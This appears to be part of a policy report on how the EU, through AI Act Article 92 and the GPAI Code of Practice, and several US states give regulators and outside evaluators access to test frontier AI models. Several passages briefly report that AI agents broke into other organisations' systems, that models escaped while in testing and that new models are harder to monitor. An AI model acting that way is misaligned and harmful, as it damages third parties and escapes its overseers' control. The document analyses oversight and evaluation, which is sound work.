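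A sensible rule would probably combine a fixed interval with a few events that leave a clear record, such as the first time a company lets an agent start training runs. Regulators would still need to know that the model exists. The EU's notification duty helps with this for the models it covers. METR suggested in March 2025 that the US federal government prepare to require reports of training runs above a certain size.

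## The European Commission's power to demand access

Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to order the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it, to give access to the model for examination. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. According to the current text on the Commission's *Article 92* page, access is through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API (application programming interface) is the connection through which other software uses a model.

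*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) details what the European Commission can request, which goes well beyond source code. The Commission can ask for the weights, the computers that host the model, and whatever access the provider's own staff have. No other public authority covered here has a comparable power on paper. As of early December, there was no public sign that the Commission had used this power.

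### From a suspicion to an order

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, can open an evaluation on either of two grounds.

Under Article 92, the Office can check whether the provider of any general-purpose model complies with the Act, but only if the information it has gathered under Article 91, its power to demand documents, is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, but only for systemic-risk models. Article 92 doesn't require it to request documents before doing so. The article mentions in particular investigations that follow a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Scientific Panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

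Suppose a provider reports that its filters stop nearly all requests for help with cyberattacks. The AI Office asks for the test records and receives a two-page summary. Because it asked first and the summary doesn't contain enough information, the Office can now open an evaluation to check compliance. If the Scientific Panel had warned that the model could take down hospital networks, the Office could have opened an evaluation without first requesting the records.

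On either ground, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Article 92 requires only consultation, so the Board can't veto an evaluation, but it could delay one. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Board met on 18 November and expected to meet next in early March. If consultation had to wait for a full meeting, an evaluation planned in December would be delayed by about three months. However, Article 92 doesn't require a meeting, so the Office can presumably consult members in writing.

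Before requesting access, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests, safeguards and other precautions. Outsiders don't know which checkpoints and helpful-only versions a company keeps, so the dialogue could help the Office learn what to ask for. The dialogue has no time limit, but if a provider tries to draw it out, the Office can end it and issue an order.

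The Commission orders access through a formal decision. The decision must give the legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for failing to provide access. It must also specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of the access. Article 5(2) of the regulation lets the Commission use its investigative powers, including this one, without first opening infringement proceedings.

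### What the order can cover

Article 2 of the regulation names six kinds of access. The right-hand column gives examples of what an evaluator could do with each.

| Access | Possible use |
|---|---|
| APIs | Send large numbers of prompts, attack the deployed safeguards |
| Internal access | Use the model as staff do, with their tools and permissions |
| Source code | Check how the filters and the agent software work |
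| Model weights | Fine-tune the model, read activations, calculate gradients |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check which filters run on which traffic |
| Inspecting and modifying the system state | Pause an agent partway through a task, change something and see what it does next |

The list is open-ended. Access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and the Commission can ask for more than that. But the access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, so the Commission can't demand everything in every case. It would struggle to justify ordering a developer to hand over the weights to test whether the public product refuses questions about nerve agents, but it might well justify such an order to test whether a little fine-tuning restores knowledge that the developer tried to remove.

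The reference to employees saves the Commission from having to guess what a company has. If some staff work with a helpful-only model, the Commission can ask for the same access. The reference is less useful for anything that no employee has. The regulation doesn't mention versions without safeguards, and a provider could say it never made a helpful-only version of the model in question.

The Commission could reply that the regulation forbids "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A filter that blocks the test questions seems a clear example. Refusal training is a harder case, because a provider could argue that it is part of the model rather than a constraint on access to it. The Commission could also ask for the weights, or for fine-tuning access, and have its evaluators remove the refusals themselves. It would avoid most of this argument by naming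 the version it wants in its order.

The Commission can also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before each response) and throughput (how many responses the model can give in a set time). Without them, a provider could make a test useless by slowing it down. Collecting the 30,000 answers needed to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 would take 50 hours at ten requests a minute, but about three weeks at one request a minute. Latency matters more for agents, which often must wait for one response before requesting the next. An extra 30 seconds on each of 2,000 steps would add nearly 17 hours to a single run.

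Each order has its own deadline, as the regulation sets no standard one. The provider must give access "without undue delay" within that deadline. It can ask for an extension if it gives reasons before the deadline expires, and the Commission then considers whether the delay would harm the investigation.

The Commission may also require a provider to disable logging that could record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This keeps the test questions secret from the developer, but it also removes a record that could help catch theft or misuse.

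Article 92 covers access to the model, so evaluators who need internal test results or incident records have to rely on Article 91. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. Together, these powers could give an evaluator roughly the mix of data and interviews that METR had at Anthropic in autumn 2026, plus hands-on access to models, which METR did not have.

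### Who does the testing

The AI Office can test a model itself or have the Commission appoint independent experts. The Commission can find experts through a public call, which it may also use to set up a standing list of people it can appoint later without another selection procedure. Such a list would probably matter most in an emergency, when there is no time for a new call. The Commission can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or use a procedure under the EU's general financial rules.

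Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether they share ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's earlier appointments as a Commission evaluator and any contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Each expert makes a declaration of interest and must remain independent throughout the appointment.

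The Commission must take these contracts "into account", but they don't automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would have been a mistake, because METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all tested frontier models by arrangement with developers, and few organisations without such arrangements have comparable experience. But an expert might go easy on a company it hopes to work for later, and Article 3 includes no waiting period after an appointment ends. By contrast, the outside lawyers and technical experts who examine the Commission's file on a provider's behalf must tell the Commission if they take a job with that provider or a competitor within three years after the investigation.

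The Commission must also assess whether an expert has adequate security protocols or can use someone else's. The expert must maintain these protocols for the whole appointment and is bound by professional secrecy.

A provider can object to an expert but has no veto. It may submit "reasoned observations" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria in Article 92, and the Commission may end the appointment if these "manifestly and unequivocally prove" it. (The clause refers to the wrong paragraph of Article 3, apparently a drafting error.) The Commission may also dismiss an expert if there is serious doubt about the expert's independence or if the expert's security measures lapse. The strict standard for objections makes sense, because a provider that could easily remove experts could delay an evaluation for months. But a provider with a reasonable but unproven worry about a competitor's former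 contractor may have to give that person access.

### What changed after the consultation

The Commission published a draft of the regulation and invited comments from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Judging by the summary of the draft in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the Commission gave up little in the final text.

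| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of access | The six kinds above, plus employee-level access | The same |
| Logging | Provider may have to "disable and remove" it | Provider may have to "disable" it |
| Speed of access | In a timely and effective manner | Without undue delay and within the order's time limit |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
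| Urgent interim measures | Allowed before proceedings open | The same |

The extra week was a concession to industry. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, had called 14 days "disproportionately tight". Dropping "remove" is a small but sensible change, since the Commission needs the logging off only while its evaluators work. The Future of Life Institute had welcomed the Commission's plans in its consultation response, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission left the employee-level standard, probably the most intrusive part of the draft, unchanged.

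### Fines, restrictions and emergency measures

If the Office finds that a provider has broken the rules, or that a model poses a serious systemic risk, the Commission can act under Article 93. It can tell the provider to comply or to reduce the risk, and in extreme cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

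Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion. Illinois, by comparison, can fine a large developer at most $3 million for a repeated violation. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the EU fines also apply to refused access and to false, incomplete or misleading answers to an information request. The Commission can therefore fine a provider for keeping evaluators out without proving that its model is dangerous.

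Fines take time, however. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, and the provider can ask to see the file. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. Each request for access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, and the period is paused while a case is before the EU's Court of Justice. A provider therefore can't easily escape a fine by stalling, but it could still delay access until the model is obsolete, which may be valuable to a company that releases a new model every few months.

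Article 5(3) of the regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission must find prima facie (at first sight) that the provider has infringed the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

It is unclear how well this would work against a provider that refuses access. The refusal could count as the apparent infringement, but the Commission would still have to show an urgent risk of serious damage, which is difficult for a model it hasn't been able to test. It might have to rely on incidents, whistleblowers or the capabilities of similar models.

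### What the power leaves out

Only the Commission can demand access under Article 92. An academic who thinks a chatbot breaks the rules may be able to report it through the AI Office's complaint tool, but neither academics nor evaluators hired by a developer get a right to examine the model. Even members of the Scientific Panel get access only if the Commission appoints them to evaluate the model.

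Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to evaluate models on a schedule or before release, so a provider could release ten models without the Commission testing any of them. Neither the article nor the regulation requires the Commission to publish its findings. It remains unsettled whether the power covers a model that its developer uses only internally.

Models put on the market before August 2025 are less likely to face a compliance evaluation soon. Their providers generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The later deadline matters little at the frontier, where models from mid-2025 are already outdated.

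According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission warns in its guidelines that companies which haven't signed the Code of Practice may get more requests for information and model access than signatories do. Christoph names Meta as the most prominent large company that hasn't signed. So far, though, the Commission's most public inquiries have concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed.

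### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office has started by requesting documents. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers received a request, most of them not yet in informal contact with the Office.

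That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, which brought more pressure. In September a Commission spokesperson said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could evaluate models or even recall them. In October the Office sent requests to both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. According to Uuk, the Office later asked for more detail, including on reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

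The Commission is still at that stage. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson on 6 December as saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The article cites Bloomberg as reporting that formal proceedings against the two companies could open in December or January. If the Office judges the replies insufficient, it will also have met the condition for a compliance evaluation.

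By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, Cornelißen reports. This testing probably wasn't done under Article 92. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model before the Commission's powers took effect, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Such offers may be one reason the Commission hasn't needed an order, but the arrangement depends on companies continuing to make them.

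Another reason may be doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape while still in testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Stanciuc reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Critics want the Commission to move faster. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. An open letter from researchers, three nonprofits and two other members of the Parliament urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. It argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to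 check claims about computing power and test results.

Four months isn't long for a new regulator, and Article 92 requires the Commission to request documents before it evaluates compliance. Christoph notes that under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect but imposed no fines in the first year. By contrast, an evaluation on the systemic-risk ground requires no earlier request for documents, and that ground seems intended for situations like a summer in which models attacked real companies.

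### Whether the AI Office can do the work

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, but far fewer work on the safety of advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure. At the end of that month, the Commission announced 38 more staff for the Office, McNeil reports. In late September, the New York Times still counted only about 40 people in the safety unit, so many of the new staff had either not arrived or joined other parts of the Office.

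Before enforcement began, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had attracted some strong technical staff, including people from Google and AISI, but still had no head of the safety unit or lead scientific adviser. The Office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whose work includes model testing and evaluation, as lead scientific adviser.

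A rough calculation helps to put these numbers in perspective. METR's eleven-week project at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about 28 person-weeks. If ten of the safety unit's forty people did nothing but evaluations for 44 weeks a year, they could in principle complete

(10 × 44) / 28 ≈ 16

projects of that size. This is more than enough for the few companies at the frontier, so headcount alone doesn't explain the lack of an evaluation.

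But METR had years of practice and a company that wanted it there. An evaluator working under a Commission order may have neither, and would also need lawyers to handle disputes over access. Good tests also take time to build. AISI spent five months on a single cyber range, with help from a security firm. The safety unit's staff also have to read replies to information requests and follow up incident reports. By borrowing existing tests and appointing outside experts, the Office could probably manage one or two well-chosen evaluations a year, but not regular testing of every major release. Outside help is limited too, since Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as thinner than the Office's own small team. He also cites the nonprofit Pour Demain, which recommends that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

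The Office is still working out how evaluations with the deepest access should run. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, from 27 November, invites proposals for an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which outsiders get employee-like access to a company over an extended period. The Office's questions include which internal records such evaluators should see, how long they should stay, who should settle disputes over the scope of their work and when a company may redact their findings. An earlier workshop covered the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission could already legally demand employee-like access, but it would have to answer most of these questions in its order.

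## The EU Code of Practice and evaluators engaged by developers

The Commission hasn't yet used its power to examine models, so outside testing under the AI Act depends for now on evaluators that developers choose and engage. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, lists what those evaluators should get, including activations, gradients and helpful-only models. But it calls only for "adequate" access and makes much of the list subject to what is "appropriate", so a developer and an evaluator could expect very different access under the same clause.

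### A voluntary code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce their systemic risks, but it doesn't prescribe a method. The voluntary Code sets one out, and the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission says providers that don't sign must show compliance by other means. They can argue that a different set of tests, perhaps without outside evaluators, is enough.

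The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. The Code also seems to give evaluators no rights of their own. An evaluator who gets too little access can tell the AI Office, but probably can't sue the developer.

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) had reported about 26. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on evaluators. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance*. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list.

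Few of the signatories have to engage evaluators. The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and companies with no plans for such models don't have to sign the chapter. The absence of Meta and the Chinese developers from the signatories matters more. Where these companies publish their weights, evaluators can fine-tune the models and read their activations without permission, but only after release, when nobody can recall the weights.

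### Access before release

Appendix 3.5 of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test a model, in addition to their own staff. The duty applies to each systemic risk separately, so a developer that engages an evaluator to look for loss of control still needs someone qualified to test for the Code's other specified risks, such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

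Appendix 3.4 describes what adequate resources include, for the developer's own teams and for outsiders alike:

- **Access** to activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought or other technical details, and to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists".
- **Information** such as the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results.
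- **Time** to design, run and analyse the tests, with at least 20 business days as the usual figure.
- **Other resources**, including enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineering help to find bugs or refusals that would make the model look less capable.

The wording leaves some doubt about what is compulsory. The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, which would make everything on the access list obligatory. But the clause reads "including, as appropriate", which lets the developer argue that a particular test doesn't call for gradients. "As appropriate" may not apply to the version with the fewest mitigations, which comes later in the sentence after a second "access to", so an evaluator could reasonably argue that the developer must always provide that version. The clause covers that version only "if it exists", so a developer that never trains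 a helpful-only model doesn't have to make one for the evaluator.

Fine-tuning isn't on the list, although the experiments on hidden capabilities support it more strongly than any other form of deeper access. An evaluator can still make a good case for it under Appendix 3.2, which requires evaluations to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, listing fine-tuning as an example, and to match what the relevant attackers could do. Outside evaluations must meet the same standard under Appendix 3.5. If the developer's own risk scenario involves a thief who retrains the stolen model, an evaluator who can only send prompts can't meet it.

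Appendix 3.5 also bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' express permission. Evaluators can therefore permit some automated monitoring if they want the developer to help watch for incidents.

In return, evaluators must have suitable information security and agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. The Code's rules on insider threats also apply, so a developer can insist on background checks for anyone who might be able to read or change unreleased weights.

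The developer must describe in its Model Report to the AI Office the access and resources it gave its own teams and outside evaluators. The Office can then see any gap and ask why it exists, for example if staff had four weeks with access to gradients while the outside evaluator had four days with a chat interface. The developer must also explain how it chose the evaluator and attach any available report. Evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, subject to existing confidentiality duties.

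### Access after release

Measure 3.5 gives independent evaluators a second way to get access to a model, as part of monitoring it once it is on the market. Signatories must offer "adequate free access" to an adequate number of these evaluators and publish their criteria for judging applications. They can provide access through an interface, on their premises, on hardware they supply, or by publishing the weights.

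| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Evaluators the developer engages | Applicants who meet published criteria |
| Versions | Those with the fewest mitigations | The most capable on the market, and its counterpart with the fewest mitigations |
| Written reasoning | As appropriate | If available |
| Activations, gradients, logits | As appropriate | Not mentioned |
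| Developer's use of test data | No storing or analysis without permission | Only to assess and reduce systemic risk; no training on it without permission |
| Publication | Evaluator keeps control, within confidentiality duties | Developer can normally delay it by at most 30 business days |
| Protection from retaliation | Not mentioned | Yes, on conditions |

The protection covers both legal and technical retaliation, so a signatory can't sue evaluators or close their accounts because of their testing or the findings they publish. To keep it, evaluators must not:

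- deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
- deliberately access, change or use confidential user data unlawfully;
- deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public;
- use their findings to threaten anyone.

Evaluators must also follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under that procedure, the developer can delay publication by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

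The promise is valuable to academics, who may otherwise break a company's terms of use when they try to jailbreak its product. Its main weakness is that it seems to cover only evaluators the company has accepted. It may not protect a researcher who is rejected and then tests the public product from an ordinary account. It also doesn't bind third parties, such as the owner of a system that an agent damages during a test.

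Oddly, evaluators engaged before release have no equivalent protection or publication deadline. They have to negotiate both in their contracts, at the stage when a bad finding would harm the developer most.

### What "appropriate" and "adequate" mean

The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods. Best practice is what providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risks at a given time. The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes further than best practice, and more innovative methods go further still. The glossary does not define "adequate", the word that governs evaluators' access as a whole.

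Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, and asks for fine-tuning access and activations. The developer offers only queries to a version with its filters off, and argues that this is best practice because its competitors give outsiders no more. The evaluator replies that the state of the art is higher, and cites Che and colleagues, whose fine-tuning recovered biology knowledge that prompt-based attacks had not. The developer has a better argument against providing activations. It can cite *AuditBench*, where black-box tools did better than most white-box ones, and argue that activations would be useful but aren't "necessary".

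Neither side is clearly misreading the Code. Best practice is a weak standard for access because it depends on what developers accept. If no developer lets outsiders calculate gradients, withholding them is best practice. Establishing what developers currently do also takes some work. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' practices with the Code's measures, but such comparisons go out of date quickly.

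Other parts of the Code favour the evaluator. Its first recital states that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art evaluations, and signatories accept that the Code should be read in light of its purpose. I expect a regulator to side with the evaluator on fine-tuning, where the evidence is strong, and to decide on activations and gradients test by test.

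The loose wording lets the standard rise without a new Code, which is an advantage. According to the European Commission, the AI Office's January 2027 workshop is meant to gather expert views on state-of-the-art embedded evaluations. If regulators come to treat employee-like access as the state of the art for some risks, signatories may have to offer it for those risks. The drafters also recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and asked the AI Office to issue guidance in the meantime.

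### Two ways out of outside testing

The first exemption covers a "similarly safe or safer" model. Suppose a developer releases model A in March, after outsiders have tested whether it can help with biological weapons. In June it wants to release model B, which is cheaper to run. B scores 79% on a virology benchmark, compared with A's 80%, and is slightly less capable overall. If the developer foresees no materially different way for B to cause biological harm, and knows of no difference that would materially increase the risk, B needs no outside biological test, and the developer doesn't have to offer outsiders free access to B to assess that risk after release. If B is better than A at hacking, it still needs an outside cyber test.

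This is sensible for a minor update and leaves scarce evaluators free for new models. But the developer runs the benchmarks itself and decides which differences are negligible. If a broken tool or a few refusals lowered B's score, no outsider would be there to notice.

A developer might also try to use B as the reference for a slightly better model C, then C for D, to avoid outside testing while capabilities gradually increase. The Code probably doesn't allow this. A reference model released since the Code's publication must have gone through the full risk assessment, and the Code elsewhere treats exempted steps as parts of that assessment still to be completed. The developer skipped one of those steps for B, so it would have to compare C with A.

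The second exemption applies when a developer fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early. The Code's example is a public call open for 20 business days. Suppose a developer planning a September release opens a call in June for evaluators of harmful manipulation, and three organisations apply. One has no relevant experience, another has poor security, and the third is qualified but rejects the developer's terms on publication. The developer releases the model on schedule without an outside test of that risk. It has to justify this to the AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

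Because the exemption refers to failing to *appoint* an evaluator, it could cover a failed negotiation as well as a real shortage of evaluators. A developer could offer too little money or time and then report that nobody suitable had accepted. The AI Office could reject that explanation, but perhaps only after the model's release.

The Office is working on a partial remedy. The European Commission reports that, at a workshop in July 2026, the Office showed experts from 19 organisations a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It says the workshop concerned evaluators that providers engage, not the experts whom the Commission can appoint itself. If the Office published its scores, a developer would find it harder to claim that no qualified evaluator exists, but the scores wouldn't help if the good evaluators were all busy.

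### The dispute over mandatory testing

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments that applied only to models with systemic risk. One of them covered outside assessment, with separate measures for before and after a model's release. The final Code's chapter on these models has ten commitments, and none is devoted to outside assessment. The duty before release moved to an appendix on model evaluations, and the duty after release became part of market monitoring. Both are less prominent there, but signatories still have to follow them.

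The industry paper *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* argued that outside assessment should be optional. It cited Recital 114 of the AI Act, which allows internal or external testing as appropriate. It also argued that few outsiders are qualified to assess systemic risks, that the science is young, and that nobody has established how to tell whether an external test is valid. It proposed encouraging outside assessment only when a model poses additional risks, the developer lacks the expertise to assess them, and qualified assessors are available.

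The legal argument has some force because the Act doesn't expressly require outside testing. A company that hasn't signed the Code could rely on the same recital. But the recital's phrase "as appropriate" could also be read to mean that internal testing isn't enough for the most dangerous models. The European Commission now describes external evaluators as a key element of assessing and mitigating systemic risks under Article 55.

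The proposed conditions were much weaker than the legal argument. The largest developers employ many of the world's best evaluators, so they could nearly always claim enough in-house expertise. Outside testing is meant to address a different problem, the developer's commercial interest in the result.

The drafters instead made external evaluation the default. A signatory must engage external evaluators unless the model is similarly safe or its search for evaluators fails. The Code's only example of a search is a four-week public call. Industry may have had more success in limiting the depth of access. The paper objected to the third draft's emphasis on white-box and grey-box access, and the final text still names activations and gradients but qualifies them with "as appropriate".

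### What signatories have disclosed

Outsiders can't fully check whether signatories keep these promises, because the complete Model Reports go to the AI Office and the public gets summaries at most. The companies' publications are often vaguer than the Code.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its framework under the Code, states that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", who "may include" independent evaluators. By contrast, signatories to the Code *will* ensure outside evaluation unless an exemption applies. OpenAI also describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may suit that risk better than testing before release, but the Code makes no exception for manipulation.

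This doesn't prove a breach, because OpenAI may have told the AI Office more, and its practice looks better than its wording. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, and METR received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) mentions its network of outside testers and work with the British and American government institutes, but doesn't specify how deeply any of them can examine a model.

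Google has become more open about who tests its models. It named no outside evaluators of Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares companies' practices with the Code's requirements. For Gemini 3, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. The names alone don't show whether these evaluators had access to a version without safeguards or enough time to test it.

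Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes beyond Appendix 3.4 in some respects. But in its autumn project, METR didn't test the unreleased models itself, so the project can't replace the hands-on tests that the Code requires for each risk.

The promise of access after release should be easier to check, because signatories have to publish their selection criteria. OpenAI's framework contains none, although the company could publish them elsewhere. A researcher can test whether a signatory takes Measure 3.5 seriously by looking for the criteria, applying for the version with the fewest mitigations, and seeing what the company offers.

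## Auditors and evaluators under US state law

California and New York require large frontier developers to disclose how they use outside assessors, but don't require them to use any. Illinois will require a yearly compliance audit from 2028. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a bill that would also send evaluators to examine a developer's most capable models at least every 120 days, which would be a first for a US state. The Massachusetts House has not agreed to it, and the bill will fail unless both chambers pass a common version by 5 January 2027.

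### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that developers in both states must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them, but that neither state requires an audit. *Solving The RAISE Act Like a (fictional) New York Detective* adds that New York doesn't specify what form an outside assessment should take or who is qualified to do one, and doesn't require anyone to share the results with regulators. A developer could comply by accurately describing very limited use of third parties.

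The published framework can still help evaluators a little, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. A company that had promised outside testers a helpful-only model for four weeks could be fined if it gave them only a chat window for three days. Companies can avoid that risk by promising less. For example, a framework that says the company "may" consult outside experts, as the one OpenAI wrote for the EU does, is almost impossible to break on this point.

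Legislators in both states had considered requiring audits. California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) reported that a requirement for independent audits from 2030 was removed from SB 53, one of several changes made to address opponents' concerns. New York's legislature initially passed an audit requirement too, but according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*, it was removed during months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California now wants mandatory AI audits.

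### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the findings.

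Levi and colleagues describe this as an audit of compliance with the act's obligations. The engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one Pritzker signed, limits the audit to Section 10. That section covers the company's framework, its reports on new models, its summaries of internal risks and its public statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15, so an auditor might not have to check whether the company met it.

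The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It must also describe the information the auditor reviewed, so readers should be able to tell whether the auditor tested anything or only read documents. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Under the engrossed text, state officials who ask for the report also get a redacted copy, so the auditor may see more than the officials who enforce the law.

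### What "materials reasonably necessary" could include

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. The access clause doesn't mention models, weights or versions without safeguards. No court has interpreted it, and the first audits are more than a year away.

A company has a decent argument that the clause doesn't require it to give its auditor access to its models. The clause's only example of "materials" is documents, and the security measures it allows, such as limits on note-taking and copying, are suited to reading documents. The auditor can reply that the clause says "including, but not limited to", so "materials" can cover more than documents. The company must also implement and comply with the framework it writes, and documents don't always show whether it has done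 so.

How much the auditor needs therefore depends on what the framework promises. Here are some invented promises and what it might take to check them:

| Promise in the framework | Evidence the auditor needs | Is access to a model necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| We test every new model for help with biological weapons | Dated results and transcripts | No |
| We run those tests on a helpful-only model | Records of the version tested | Probably not |
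| Our filters stop 99% of harmful biology requests | The company's measurements, or a new test | Perhaps, with the filters on |
| Light fine-tuning doesn't restore knowledge we removed | The company's experiment, or a repeat of it | Perhaps, with fine-tuning |
| We protect unreleased weights from theft | Access logs, staff permissions, security tests | No |

For the third and fourth promises, the auditor could appeal to ordinary auditing practice. Financial auditors sometimes repeat a client's procedure themselves instead of relying on the client's record, a practice they call reperformance. The Illinois audit must follow generally accepted auditing standards, so an auditor could ask to repeat a test on the company's premises. The request would be easier to defend if the company's records were incomplete or contradicted each other.

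An auditor could also argue that it needs access to the model to check the company's public statements. Section 10 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company says its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, the most direct way to check is to question a version without safeguards. However, the ban doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. To decide whether the company broke the rule, the auditor therefore mainly needs to know what the company knew at the time. That information is in the company's test results and internal messages, so the ban supports a request for those records better than a request for the model.

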